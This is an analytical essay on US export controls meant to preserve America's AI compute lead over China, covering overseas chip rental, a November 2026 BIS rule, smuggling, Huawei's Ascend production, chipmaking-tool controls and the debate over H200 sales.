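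The Wall Street Journal, as quoted in Political Wire's *New Rule Just Gave America the Edge Over China in AI* (2026), reported that overseas rental supplied up to a quarter of Chinese companies' computing power. ChinaTechNews attributes the estimate of a quarter to the Institute for Progress, which may also be the Journal's source. The estimate is for the whole country, and some developers relied on rental much more heavily, as Moonshot did to train Kimi K3.

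Amodei's early view was that rental matters less than sales because an American provider can cut it off, and this has some merit. A smuggled chip may run in China for years, whereas a rented one stays in a data centre that still needs American chips and spare parts. The government can put pressure on the owner, and if the Chinese tenant leaves, an American company may be able to use the chips instead.

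But many of the companies renting to Chinese developers were not American, so Washington could not simply tell them to stop. BIS could have attached conditions when it licensed the chips for export, but Tan notes that it did not. Stanciuc (2026), in *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips*, reported that that August, after the release of Kimi K3, American officials were still working out how Chinese companies rented chips. A developer can train a model on chips rented for a few months and keep it permanently, so by then cutting off Moonshot's access could slow its next model but could not take back Kimi K3.

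Some of the delay may have been deliberate. Tan describes rental as a lever that the United States can pull only once. While Chinese developers relied on foreign data centres, Washington could threaten to cut them off in a crisis, and its intelligence agencies might have been able to learn what they were doing, at least when they used American providers. A ban ends both advantages and gives China another reason to make its own chips. This argument was reasonable while Chinese developers rented a few thousand chips at a time, but it became much weaker once Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on rented chips.

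### The rule of November 2026

The new rule took effect on 19 November 2026. BIS (2026) issued it, but the Treasury and the National Security Council directed its drafting. Sellers need a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know it will provide significant computing power to Chinese companies. The rule covers companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or any other country under an American arms embargo, so a Chinese company cannot avoid it by renting through a Singaporean subsidiary.

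Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the limit as 12 million points of total processing performance, BIS's measure of raw speed. An H100 scores about 16,000, so the limit is roughly 750 H100s, or about 330 B200s. INF Tech's 2,300 Blackwells would be well over it. At full speed, 750 H100s would take more than ten years to do the calculations used to train Grok 4, so a data centre below the limit is of little use for training frontier models. Data centres that share work over a network count as one, which makes it harder to split a training run between several small sites.

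The rule also covers chips that are already abroad. An owner that starts renting them to Chinese companies above the limit needs a licence for the change of use. Data centres that already had such customers must obtain a licence within 90 days, by 17 February 2027, or "face future export restrictions". To curb smuggling as well as rental, the rule now also requires sellers to get a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion, unless the buyer is a qualifying company with an American headquarters or parent.

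Several gaps remain:

- **Knowledge.** The requirement depends on what the parties know about the data centre's customers. A Chinese developer can hide behind shell companies, and the rule does not set up a general system of identity checks for people who rent chips.
- **American data centres.** Selling chips to a company inside the United States is not an export, so the new requirement does not close off rental there. Tan warned that a rule covering only foreign data centres would encourage Chinese companies to rent American ones. They may be reluctant, because the US government can gather intelligence more easily at home.
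- **Existing contracts.** A data centre that already has all the chips it needs may not be frightened by the threat of losing future supplies, at least until it wants to expand.
- **Licences.** BIS can approve applications, so the rule's effect will depend on how many it grants.

Even with these gaps, the rule will make large rentals much harder. Training a frontier model takes thousands of chips, a great deal of power and a customer who can pay for them, so a provider would find it hard to be honestly mistaken about who that customer is. Nvidia had already begun to limit rentals before the rule appeared. Downing reported that it had set its overseas partners a 51 per cent quota for non-Chinese customers. Moonshot's cancelled deal in Indonesia is an early sign that the pressure is working, but few data centres will have to show they have complied before February.

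### Can the government enforce the controls?

BIS is a small agency for this task. Congress gave it $191 million for the 2024 fiscal year to cover export controls on every kind of product and destination, less than a tenth of the value of the servers in the Supermicro case. Tan cites assessments by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit agency, that BIS already struggled to enforce its controls on physical hardware. The new rule adds the customers of foreign data centres to its work. Meanwhile, ChinaTechNews cites a New York Times report that China's Ministry of State Security has made evading the controls on AI technology a national priority.

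More money would help BIS, but officials had identified Megaspeed by May 2025. If the reports about Commerce are right, a better-funded BIS might still have waited until the scandal forced it to act.

Location checks could reduce the need for inspections. A trusted computer sends a chip a message that only that chip can answer, then measures how long the reply takes. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If a computer in Singapore receives the reply within 10 milliseconds of sending the message, the chip must be within 1,500 kilometres, which rules out mainland China. Each chip would hold its own secret key, so copying serial numbers would not defeat the check. The Chip Security Act, which members of Congress introduced in 2025, would require exporters to include location verification in controlled chips.

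Location checks could have quickly shown which of Megaspeed's 50,000 missing chips were still where the company said they were. They could not have stopped the others from running in China unless the chips could also shut themselves down. Smugglers could disconnect a chip from the internet, but investigators would at least know which chips had stopped replying. Location checks also don't stop Chinese developers from renting chips overseas, because those chips are where their owners say they are.

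The Remote Access Security Act would address rental by letting BIS require a licence for access to the computing power itself, including in American data centres, instead of relying on controls over the chips. It would not oblige BIS to use this power. The House passed the bill by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026, but the Senate had still not approved it in early December. *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a brief from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, argues that the Senate version defines cloud services too narrowly. ChinaTechNews wants Congress to add a requirement that cloud providers verify their customers' identities, and ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the government cannot know how Chinese companies use American compute without some system of this kind.

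### How large a leak can the argument bear?

The earlier estimate of a 7x compute ratio between the two countries includes smuggled chips but not overseas rental. If a third of the compute installed in China is smuggled, the ratio without smuggling would be about 10.5x. If rental supplies a quarter of all the compute Chinese companies use, including it lowers the ratio to about 5.3x. Under these assumptions, smuggling and rental together supply half of the compute Chinese companies use, which is close to Grunewald's estimate. The table shows the lead each ratio implies under the earlier formula, for two growth rates of effective compute.

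| Chinese compute includes | Compute ratio | Lead at 16x growth a year | Lead at 50x growth a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No leaks | 10.5x | 10 months | 7 months |
| Smuggled chips | 7x | 8 months | 6 months |
| Smuggled and rented chips | 5.3x | 7 months | 5 months |

Leaks therefore shorten the US lead by two or three months. If smuggling were at the top of Epoch AI's range, the ratio would be about 4x and the remaining lead would be four to six months. Rhodium Group projects that strict enforcement combined with an end to licensed H200 sales would raise the 2027 ratio from 6x to 12x, an effect of similar size.

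If American developers want to spend three months on safety and still be three months ahead, they need a six-month lead. That requires 4 times the effective compute of Chinese developers if effective compute grows 16-fold a year, and 7 times if it grows 50-fold. At the slower rate, smuggling and rental could supply about three-fifths of Chinese compute before the lead fell below six months, so the argument holds at the present level of leakage. At the faster rate, they could supply only about a third, and the government would have to stop either rental or smuggling almost completely. Rental is easier to stop because large data centres are hard to hide.

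These national figures may understate how much the leaks help the best Chinese developers. Smuggled and rented chips go to whoever will pay for them, and a company such as Moonshot may depend on them for most of its training. A developer that got four-fifths of its compute this way and then lost it would fall about five months further behind at 50x growth, more than twice the effect on the country as a whole.

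Even so, better enforcement cannot turn a short lead into a long one. If developers spent a quarter of their lead on safety, as in Amodei's original example, stopping every leak would give them only two or three more weeks for safety work.

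## How soon could Chinese-made chips replace American ones?

If the United States blocked chip smuggling and overseas rental, Chinese developers would depend on the American chips they already own and on Chinese-made ones. Amodei told ChinaTalk that the 10 to 15 years China would probably need to catch up were like "an eternity" in AI. His argument can therefore hold even if China eventually succeeds at chipmaking, as long as Chinese chips stay scarce or weak until about 2030, by which time he expected the decisive period to be over.

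Epoch AI assumes that Huawei accounts for about 80 per cent of the computing power in Chinese-made AI chips. Huawei designs its chips and sells them under the name Ascend. SMIC manufactures the processors, and CXMT is the largest Chinese memory maker.

### What China still has to master

**Chip design.** Huawei's main chip for 2026, the Ascend 950, does about half as many calculations a second as Nvidia's H100, released in 2022, and about a seventh as many as Nvidia's current B300. Epoch AI expected the gap to reach 17.5x in 2027, which is consistent with comparing the 950 to Nvidia's next chip, Rubin. But according to *华为全联接大会* (董, 2026), in September Huawei brought forward the first version of the Ascend 960 by nine months, to early 2027. The 960 should be twice as fast as the 950, so the gap would be about 9x if Huawei keeps to that date.

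**Manufacture.** SMIC cannot buy extreme ultraviolet machines, so it prints the finest layers in several passes on older deep ultraviolet machines, which is slower and more expensive. Its best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, compared with 224 million for the TSMC process that Nvidia will use for Rubin. SMIC's next process should be about 20 per cent denser. Epoch AI expects TSMC to keep its twofold advantage through 2030, because Chinese extreme ultraviolet machines probably won't be ready before then. Huawei itself says that mainland China will lag in manufacturing for "a relatively long time".

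**Yield** is the share of chips that work. If defects fall evenly across a wafer, the chance that a chip has none is e^(−DA), where D is the number of defects per unit of area and A is the chip's area. Yield therefore falls quickly as chips get larger. In Epoch AI's example, a process with a 70 per cent yield on small phone processors would have a yield of only 12 per cent on processors six times the size.

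Huawei's previous chip, the Ascend 910C, had two pieces of silicon of about 665 square millimetres each, while the 950 has two of about 400. At the defect rate in Epoch AI's example, the smaller size would raise the yield from 18 to 35 per cent. SMIC's real yields may be quite different, but the formula explains why Huawei would accept a smaller processor.

High-bandwidth memory is the main limit on Huawei's production. Chinese firms stockpiled about 13 million foreign memory stacks before American controls took effect at the end of 2024, and Epoch AI expects that supply to run out in 2026.

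Reports on Chinese high-bandwidth memory (HBM) seem to conflict. Futurum's *Escape Velocity* puts China one product generation behind and describes CXMT as already shipping an equivalent of HBM3E, a recent type. Wccftech's *China's Premiere Memory Maker Hits HBM3 Roadblock* reported that CXMT had not yet placed orders for mass production of the older HBM3, which it had planned to launch in the first half of 2026. These reports could both be nearly right. According to TrendForce's *Chinese AI Chipmakers Reportedly Hike Prices on HBM Costs* (2026), CXMT had begun making HBM3E on a small scale and planned a large expansion in 2027, so it could be one generation behind in technology but much further behind in production volume. Downing's *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (2026) reported on 25 November that no Chinese company was yet making HBM in volume. Huawei sells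 chips with memory of its own design but does not disclose who manufactures it.

Prices also point to a shortage. According to TrendForce, Huawei raised the price of the 950DT, the version with the fastest memory, by 20 to 50 per cent in two months, to more than 250,000 yuan (about $35,000). At the $20,000 Epoch AI had assumed for the 950DT, the B300 gave about 3.4 times as much calculating speed per dollar as the Huawei chip, and at the new price it gives about six times as much.

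### Where the 4 per cent and 2 per cent come from

The forecast that Anthropic cited put Huawei's output at 4 per cent of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027. Both numbers match those McGuire published in December 2025. He multiplied the number of chips he expected each company to make by each chip's total processing performance, the measure of speed that BIS uses. These were his high estimates for Huawei, and his middle estimates were under 3 per cent and 1 per cent.

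Epoch AI later made its own estimate by working out how many chips Huawei could equip with memory from each source:

- 750,000 chips with a slower kind of memory that Chinese factories can make in volume
- 430,000 older 910Cs with foreign memory, from the stockpile or smuggled in 2025
- 240,000 950DTs with Chinese high-bandwidth memory
- 80,000 950DTs with newly smuggled memory

That makes 1.5 million chips with the computing power of 880,000 H100s. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make 5.9 million chips in 2026, equivalent to 23 million H100s.

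| Estimate | Huawei chips in 2026 | Share of Nvidia's computing power in 2026 | Later share |
|---|---|---|---|
| McGuire, middle | 1 million | under 3% | 1% in 2027 |
| McGuire, high | 2 million | 4% | 2% in 2027 |
| Epoch AI, all memory | 1.5 million | under 4% | not estimated |
| Epoch AI, Chinese high-bandwidth memory only | 240,000 | about 0.5% | about 1% in 2028 |

The last row matters most for the years ahead, because the stockpile will be gone. Chips with foreign memory account for about two-fifths of the computing power in Epoch AI's 2026 estimate. The figure of 240,000 chips with Chinese memory may be too high if Downing is right that no Chinese company had reached volume production by late November. Without those chips, Huawei's share would be a little over 3 per cent.

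These estimates cover only Huawei and Nvidia. McGuire thought adding other companies would favour the United States. By his figures, Cambricon, another Chinese chip designer, might add about 12 per cent to Huawei's total, while Google's own chips would add about 34 per cent to Nvidia's.

The estimates also fit the data on chips already in use. Researchers believe the United States has about seven times as much AI compute as China, and that about a third of China's comes from Chinese chips. The American total is therefore about 21 times what China gets from Chinese chips, close to Epoch AI's ratio of roughly 25x for new chips.

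### Why some analysts are more optimistic about Huawei

Forecasters have underestimated Huawei before. In June 2025 the US Commerce Department expected China to make 200,000 AI chips that year. McGuire's high case was 800,000, twice the top public estimate of Huawei's plans. Epoch AI now thinks Huawei made about that many.

Foreign parts explain much of that surprise. TSMC had made nearly three million pieces of Ascend silicon in 2023 and 2024, McGuire writes, some of them for a shell company that hid Huawei's role, and the memory came from South Korea. The 2025 total is therefore weak evidence that Chinese factories can expand quickly, but better evidence that outside estimates of how many chips Huawei will finish can be off by a factor of four.

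Other optimistic assessments compare individual chips rather than production volumes. A study by MUFG, a Japanese bank, put the 910C close to the H100 in computing power, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown silicon suppliers gain traction*. That could be true even if Huawei makes very few 910Cs. The comparison also relies on specifications. The 910C has about 80 per cent of the H100's speed on paper, but DeepSeek's researchers found that it delivered about 60 per cent in use.

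Huawei compares better with Nvidia on memory bandwidth than on computing speed, and bandwidth is a fairer measure for much of the work of running models. But Epoch AI estimates that, using Chinese high-bandwidth memory alone, Huawei would still ship only 1.4 per cent as much bandwidth as Nvidia in 2026 and 3.2 per cent in 2028.

Morgan Stanley's Charlie Chan argues that Huawei is narrowing the "effective gap" by improving whole systems, including how it packages chips and links them together, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026). Epoch AI agrees that large systems are Huawei's strongest area. These systems help Huawei get more out of the chips it has, but they don't increase the number it can make.

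### Many weak chips in place of a few strong ones

A large AI job consists of many small calculations that engineers can divide among chips. As McGuire put it in ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment*, what matters is chip quality multiplied by quantity, at least up to a point.

Nvidia's standard system links 72 chips. It would take 486 of Huawei's Ascend 950 chips to match the calculating speed of one such system using B300s. Huawei's largest announced system for 2026 links 8,192 Ascend 950s, so it would be about as fast as 17 of those Nvidia systems.

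The difficulty is communication between chips, because slow links leave them idle while they wait for data. Any of the 72 chips in Nvidia's system can exchange data with any other at full speed. Huawei cannot build such a network for thousands of chips, so it connects them in groups, with fast links inside each group and slower, shared links between groups. Programmers then have to keep most of the traffic within each group. Epoch AI notes that Huawei has not published measurements of how well this works.

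More links also increase power use and breakdowns. According to 董, Huawei says that a new optical component in its next system replaces 48,000 conventional modules, doubles the time between failures and saves more than 550 kilowatts. That much power could run almost 400 H100s and their cooling. China can supply the extra power more easily than most countries because it has plenty of cheap electricity.

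Huawei can't easily make up for weaker chips by using more of them, because this takes more memory, the part it finds hardest to obtain. Each chip needs its own memory, so many weak chips use more than a few strong ones. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia gets 2.7 times as much computing power as Huawei from each gigabyte of high-bandwidth memory in 2026, and will get about 9 times as much in 2028.

Huawei said at its September conference that it had shipped more than 1,000 linked systems to over 370 customers, according to AsiaOne's *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (2026). It did not give their size. A system it displayed in July held 1,024 chips. A thousand systems of that size would use nearly all the Ascend 950s that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in the whole year, so most of the systems shipped are probably much smaller.

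### Training on Chinese chips and running on them

The best-known Chinese developers still train mostly on Nvidia chips and use Chinese chips mainly to run the finished models. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips but could not complete a training run, even with help from Huawei engineers, and went back to Nvidia chips. In May 2026 Anthropic cited US government and media reports that DeepSeek had trained its latest model on banned American chips. Alibaba, ByteDance and Moonshot rented Nvidia chips abroad.

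Huawei has shown that AI models can be trained on Chinese chips by training its Pangu models on its own Ascend chips, though it had the advantage of designing both the chips and their software. Alibaba plans to train its next model on Chinese chips, which will be a more useful test because Alibaba competes near the frontier.

Software is a large part of the problem. Programmers have spent many years improving CUDA, Nvidia's software for using its chips. Huawei's equivalent, CANN, is much less mature, so Ascend chips often spend more time idle than Nvidia's chips do. Huawei reports that 5,270 developers use its AI chips each month. If Chinese companies have to use Ascends, their engineers will find faults in CANN and help fix them, and Epoch AI thinks this could eventually make it competitive. The Ascend 950 also supports a style of programming that CUDA uses, which should make existing software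 easier to move across.

Running a model is easier because a data centre can divide its customers among many small groups of chips. DeepSeek plans to run its models on at least 160,000 Ascend 950DT chips in Inner Mongolia, half of the 950DTs that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026. An open-source project has already adapted DeepSeek's V4-Pro model to several Huawei systems, according to Tao.

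Serving customers on Ascends can still help with training, because it lets a company use its Nvidia chips to build the next model. DeepSeek's order would have the calculating speed of about 80,000 H100s but the memory bandwidth of at least 160,000, and bandwidth usually matters more when a model is generating answers. Chinese chips can therefore shorten the American lead before anyone trains a frontier model on them. A company can only free up the American chips it has, so smuggling and rental would still matter.

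### Controls on chipmaking tools

Controls on chipmaking tools can slow Huawei down because Chinese factories need tools that only a few foreign companies make. Senator Pete Ricketts and his allies call these "chokepoint" tools, meaning that China can neither build nor easily replace them.

Unlike the ban on extreme ultraviolet machines, the rules on DUV machines have gaps. Some rules apply only to particular companies or factories, so a supplier may be able to sell one Chinese buyer a machine that it could not sell to another. Servicing is another gap. A lithography machine needs spare parts and skilled engineers for as long as it runs, and a ban on new sales does not stop suppliers from servicing the machines SMIC already has. The United States restricts repairs by its own companies, but ASML is Dutch, and its main rivals, Nikon and Canon, are Japanese.

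In April 2026 members of both parties introduced the MATCH bill to close these gaps. Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion* lists its main provisions:

- a ban on exports of DUV lithography machines to anywhere in China
- limits on servicing advanced chipmaking equipment there
- restrictions, written into law, on five named Chinese chip companies
- a deadline of 150 days for allies to adopt equivalent rules, after which the United States would extend its own rules to their companies' products

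The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill on 22 April, according to AIP's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act of 2026*. Its sponsors also present it as a matter of fairness. Senator Pete Ricketts's office (2026) argues that American toolmakers are at a disadvantage while foreign rivals can sell tools that they cannot.

Presidents can now change the controls as they like, but the MATCH Act would also make them very hard to loosen, according to ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* That is an advantage for anyone who wants a lead that lasts until 2030, since the government reversed its position on chip sales twice in 2025. The risk is that the bill would force allies to give up sales on an American timetable. CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems* identifies ASML, Nikon and Canon as the bill's main targets and raises concerns about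 how broad it is. Tighter controls also give Beijing more reason to develop its own chips, as experts told AFP in Deccan Chronicle's *US Chip Curbs Threaten to Derail China's AI Labs* (2026).

The servicing limits could work fastest, because they would reduce the output of existing factories. A ban on new DUV machines would work more slowly, but it would also affect memory chip production, since CXMT needs lithography machines to expand.

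Neither measure would block Huawei's plan for the 2030s. The company intends to stack layers of circuits, a technique it calls LogicFolding, to fit more transistors into the same area without finer printing. The controls don't cover most of the machines that join the layers. China's share of sales at Besi, a Dutch company that makes some of these machines, rose from about 27 per cent in the first half of 2025 to 45 per cent in the fourth quarter.

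Huawei is starting by stacking circuits in phone chips, which are small and run cool, and does not plan to do the same in its Ascend AI chips until 2030. Large AI chips will be much harder to stack. At the defect rate in Epoch AI's example, about half of two-layer stacks of phone-sized processors would work, but only about 1 per cent of those made with the largest AI processors would. Nvidia reportedly plans to stack its own, denser circuits in 2028.

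### Will Chinese chips come too late?

Anthropic now expects transformative AI by 2028, a little later than the 2026 or 2027 that Amodei thought most likely in early 2025. 2028 is a favourable date for his argument because by then Huawei will have used up its foreign memory, and Chinese memory production will still be growing from a low base.

In Epoch AI's optimistic case for Chinese production, China devotes 18 times as much factory capacity to high-bandwidth memory as at the end of 2026, and Huawei makes chips equivalent to 12 to 18 million H100s in 2030. That is about a seventh of what Nvidia is likely to make in 2028. But if Nvidia's output kept growing at the rate Epoch AI expects between 2026 and 2028, slightly more than doubling each year, Huawei's share in 2030 would be only 3 to 4 per cent, about the same as today.

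The table applies the earlier formula for the lead to these ratios, using Huawei and Nvidia as stand-ins for the two countries and counting only the chips they make in that year. It therefore shows the lead the United States would have if Chinese developers had to rely on Chinese chips, without smuggling, rental or distillation.

| Year and assumptions | Ratio of new compute | Lead at 16x growth a year | Lead at 50x growth a year |
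|---|---|---|---|
| 2026, all of Huawei's memory sources | 25x | 14 months | 10 months |
| 2028, Chinese high-bandwidth memory only | 100x | 20 months | 14 months |
| 2030, optimistic case, Nvidia keeps growing | 29x | 15 months | 10 months |
| 2030, optimistic case, Nvidia stuck at its 2028 output | 7x | 8 months | 6 months |

The premise therefore looks sound up to 2030, even if the forecasts are far off. If Huawei made four times as many chips in 2028 as Epoch AI expects, an error as large as the Commerce Department's in 2025, the ratio would still be 25x. Ten times its domestic supply of memory would raise Huawei's output to 11 per cent of Nvidia's in 2028 and cut the lead to 7 to 10 months, but Huawei would have to smuggle in more than $40 billion worth of memory, which Epoch AI considers implausible.

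The case for controls weakens if powerful AI arrives in the 2030s. In the optimistic case, Huawei's output grows almost fourfold a year between 2028 and 2030. If both companies kept up their growth rates, Huawei would match Nvidia in about 2035, at the early end of Amodei's 10 to 15 years. But the American lead would become too short for his purposes before then. To spend three months on safety and still be three months ahead, the US would need 7 times as much compute as China at the faster growth rate, or 4 times as much at the slower one. Nvidia's advantage over Huawei would fall to 7x in about 2032 and to 4x in about 2033.

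These dates come from extending an optimistic forecast well beyond its range, and few industries grow fourfold a year for long. Huawei might take until the 2040s, or less time if advanced AI speeds up semiconductor research, as Anthropic expects. American chipmakers would also have AI's help, probably from better models, but they are closer to the physical limits of chips, while Chinese engineers would be working on problems that others have already solved.

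Smuggling and rental supply far more of the compute that Chinese developers use for training than Huawei does, so they are the bigger concern if powerful AI arrives by 2028. If it arrives in 2035, China's access to chipmaking tools would matter more, because the lead would by then depend mainly on how quickly Chinese factories had grown.

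## Would selling China American chips protect the lead better than withholding them?

If the American lead will eventually depend on how fast Chinese factories grow, it matters whether export controls speed up that growth. Jensen Huang, who ran Nvidia until November 2026, believed they did. He and David Sacks, who pushed for chip sales from inside the White House, argued that the United States would stay ahead longer by selling China slightly outdated chips than by selling it none.

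### The case for selling

Huang argues that the more chips Nvidia sells, the more programmers write for them, and the better software persuades more people to buy the chips. In Stratechery's *An Interview with Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang About Chip Controls, AI Factories* (2025), he said that half of the world's AI developers are in China. If they have to write for Huawei's chips, Huawei gains the better software and the buyers it attracts, and Huang expected Chinese technology to then spread to the rest of the world.

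Open Chinese models could help Huawei sell chips abroad. Developers in India or the Middle East can download these models for free, and if the models run best on Huawei's chips, developers have a reason to buy those chips. Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in April 2026 that it would be "a horrible outcome for our nation" if DeepSeek released a model on Huawei chips first.

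Sacks put more weight on Huawei's sales. When the administration let Nvidia resume H20 shipments in July 2025, he said this could "deprive Huawei" of business, according to Bloomberg Law's *Trump AI Czar David Sacks Defends Reversal of China Chip Curbs* (2025). If Alibaba buys Nvidia chips instead of Huawei's, Huawei has less money to design its next chip.

Chinese demand can also help pay for Nvidia's research. Huang valued the Chinese market at about $50 billion a year. He told Stratechery that the H20 ban had made Nvidia write off $5.5 billion of stock and give up $15 billion of sales, on which the US government would have collected perhaps $3 billion in tax. The write-off was a real loss, because Nvidia had designed the H20 for China. But losing the Chinese market matters less to American research than these figures suggest, because Nvidia has had more orders than it can fill. In March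 2026 Huang expected Nvidia to sell at least $1 trillion of its two newest generations of chips through 2027 and still not meet demand.

Huang wanted American customers to get the newest chips first and in the largest numbers. But he thought that withholding older chips from China achieved little, because China already had enough compute to train a model like Claude Mythos. Patel replied that there is no single threshold, because a developer with more compute reaches a dangerous capability sooner and can then run more copies of the model.

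If Huang were right about this, the controls could not provide any extra time for safety. The delays and shortages at Chinese developers suggest that Patel was closer to the truth. Patel also asked how Nvidia's chips could be good enough to beat Huawei's in China if China would do as well without them. Huang answered that people take what they can get when they have no better choice. That explains why Huawei is selling so many chips, but it also implies that better chips would make Chinese developers stronger.

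### Reinsch's dilemma

William Reinsch, the former head of the US export control system, thinks both sides of this debate are wrong. In his CSIS column, he says strict American controls encouraged foreign alternatives to American night-vision equipment, communications satellites and encryption, among other technologies. The foreign product may be worse at first, but buyers who can't get the American one still prefer it to nothing, so its maker gains customers.

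Reinsch's newest example is Anthropic. In 2026 the Trump administration imposed export controls on the company's most advanced models, and he saw the same risk that foreign buyers would switch to other suppliers. They could turn to downloadable Chinese models, which are only months behind.

Chips are harder to replace. A ban on Nvidia's chips gives Huawei a market, but separate controls make it hard for Huawei to get the memory and chipmaking tools it needs. Reinsch's precedents are therefore a better argument against controls on AI models than against controls on chips, at least while the controls on tools work.

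He is just as critical of those who want to export freely, because he expects large exports to end up in China and Russia regardless of the rules. Leaks did less harm when the United States had no hostile competitor close behind it. He concludes that too much control and too little both fail, and that there is "no clear better choice".

### Would sales starve Huawei?

Sacks's argument works only if Huawei lacks customers, but in 2026 Huawei was short of memory and buyers wanted more chips than it could make. IFP therefore expected American chips to add to China's compute instead of replacing Chinese chips. Beijing can also let companies buy American chips and still guarantee Huawei a market by telling them to buy Chinese ones too, as it already does for critical infrastructure.

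This could change in the 2030s if Huawei could make more chips than China wanted, because each Nvidia sale might then replace a Huawei sale. But by then Huawei would already have the factories that selling Nvidia chips was supposed to keep it from building.

China's drive for self-reliance in chips began before the export controls, so the controls did not create it. Contrary Research traces the drive to a 2014 national plan, eight years before the controls. The plan set up a $26.1 billion fund and aimed to make China the world leader in semiconductors by 2030. Scott Alexander argues in Astral Codex Ten that selling China advanced technology has never stopped it from learning to make its own.

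Patel pointed out to Huang that Tesla and Apple sold excellent products in China, and Chinese carmakers and phone makers caught up anyway. Huang said that computing is different because programmers build up years of work around one kind of chip and rarely want to start again. DeepSeek's failure to train R2 on Huawei chips suggests he is right that switching is hard, but it also shows why Beijing wants companies to switch before they have to.

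A weaker version of the claim is more plausible. The controls probably gave an existing government plan more money and more willing customers. The Cipher Brief argues that they promoted self-reliance by forcing Chinese companies to find their own workarounds. Alibaba had little reason to help Huawei fix its software while it could buy all the Nvidia chips it wanted.

Lifting export controls would not necessarily end China's push to make its own chips. In the week in December 2025 when President Trump approved sales of the H200, Bloomberg reported that China was considering up to $70 billion of incentives for its chipmakers (republished by Advisor Perspectives, 2025). AI Central, a newsletter, argues that every American reversal taught Chinese planners that Washington could take access away again. A Chinese company that believes this will keep preparing for the next ban even while it buys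 American chips.

### Does every chip sold cost an American developer one?

Selling China chips that Nvidia already has in stock may not deprive American buyers. IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) found only weak public evidence that selling existing H200s would do so. Nvidia had about 700,000 of them in late 2025, and sales of the H100 and H200 outside China had fallen from 791,000 in one quarter of 2024 to 23,000 in the last quarter of 2025. Some American companies might still have bought the H200s at the roughly $27,000 that Chinese buyers were paying, since the usual online price in the United States was $30,000 to $34,000.

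Making new H200s for China uses scarce memory that could go into Nvidia's more powerful B200. An H200 needs six stacks of this memory and a B200 needs eight, so 100,000 H200s take the memory of 75,000 B200s. Each B200 is more than twice as fast as an H200, so IFP calculates that American customers lose 1.7 times as much computing power as China gains. In March 2026 Nvidia stopped making H200s while it waited for Beijing's approval, and reportedly used the capacity for its newest chips, which American customers wanted.

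Selling China a million new H200s would deprive American buyers of computing power equal to 1.7 million H100s, only about 7 per cent of what IFP expected American chip companies to produce in 2026. Most of the harm to the ratio of American to Chinese computing power would come from China's gain.

Members of Congress from both parties have tried to put American buyers first through proposals including the GAIN AI Act and the AI OVERWATCH Act. Amodei supports the OVERWATCH bill. ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY POD* noted that Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business backed the GAIN bill, although the hosts said technology companies had long kept quiet for fear of losing access to Nvidia's chips.

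### What happened when Washington allowed sales

The Trump administration blocked sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China in April 2025, then agreed in July to allow them in return for 15 per cent of the revenue. Chinese regulators then banned purchases. In October Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that the company's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95 per cent to zero, according to Fortune (2025). He blamed American policy, but by then Beijing was refusing the H20.

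Trump next turned down the B30A, a cut-down version of Nvidia's best chip, and on 8 December approved the H200, the more powerful of the older chips. The United States would take 25 per cent of the revenue, according to the Atlantic Council's *Why exporting advanced chips to China endangers US AI leadership*. One justification was that the H200 was 18 months behind Nvidia's latest chips.

Developers can compensate for older chips by buying more of them, so an 18-month lag in chips need not produce an 18-month lag in models. IFP estimated that the H200 delivered 70 per cent as much training performance per dollar as the B300. A Chinese developer could therefore build a training cluster as powerful as an American one for about 50 per cent more money, and the Chinese government would probably pay part of the difference.

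The rule that put the decision into effect on 13 January 2026 replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review, as IST's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) explains. Exports to China could not exceed half the volume shipped to customers in the United States. IFP estimated that this limit would allow up to about a million H200s. Sellers also had to certify that the exports would not delay American orders or use up factory capacity that American customers needed.

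Chinese companies had reportedly ordered more than two million of the chips by January. Their government held the orders back, and the first H200s reached ByteDance and Tencent only in August, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*. Most of the licensed chips had to stay in Hong Kong, which did not have the electricity to run them.

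By November about 600,000 H200s were in storage there, while several large internet companies had received around 10,000 each, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Nvidia had sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips in the quarter ending 25 October. On 17 November Colette Kress, who had just replaced Huang as interim chief executive, said the shipments had stopped but did not say why.

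At $27,000 each, $2.4 billion pays for about 90,000 chips. Those chips provide roughly a seventh of the computing power that Epoch AI estimates was smuggled into China during 2024 and 2025. Almost a year after Trump approved the H200, legal sales had made much less difference to Chinese developers than illegal ones.

The episode counts against the theory that sales create dependence, because the Chinese government decides how dependent its companies become. Within days of the H200 decision, Sacks said "They're rejecting our chips" in an interview that Advisor Perspectives reprinted. He explained that Beijing had understood the plan to take market share from Huawei and wanted to protect the company.

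Chinese developers depended on Nvidia throughout the years of tight controls, so Washington did not need legal sales to keep them dependent. Moonshot rented Nvidia chips abroad, and others bought them from smugglers. ETO's *Acceleration or Autonomy?* describes a debate inside China, in which one camp wants to buy the best chips available because it thinks Chinese AI will otherwise fall further behind.

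Beijing's caution also prevented most of the damage that opponents of the sales had predicted. But the United States cannot rely on that caution, because Beijing could let in the 600,000 chips in Hong Kong whenever it decided that Huawei no longer needed protection, or that Chinese developers needed help more. Those chips have almost as much computing power as Epoch AI's estimate for all the smuggled chips.

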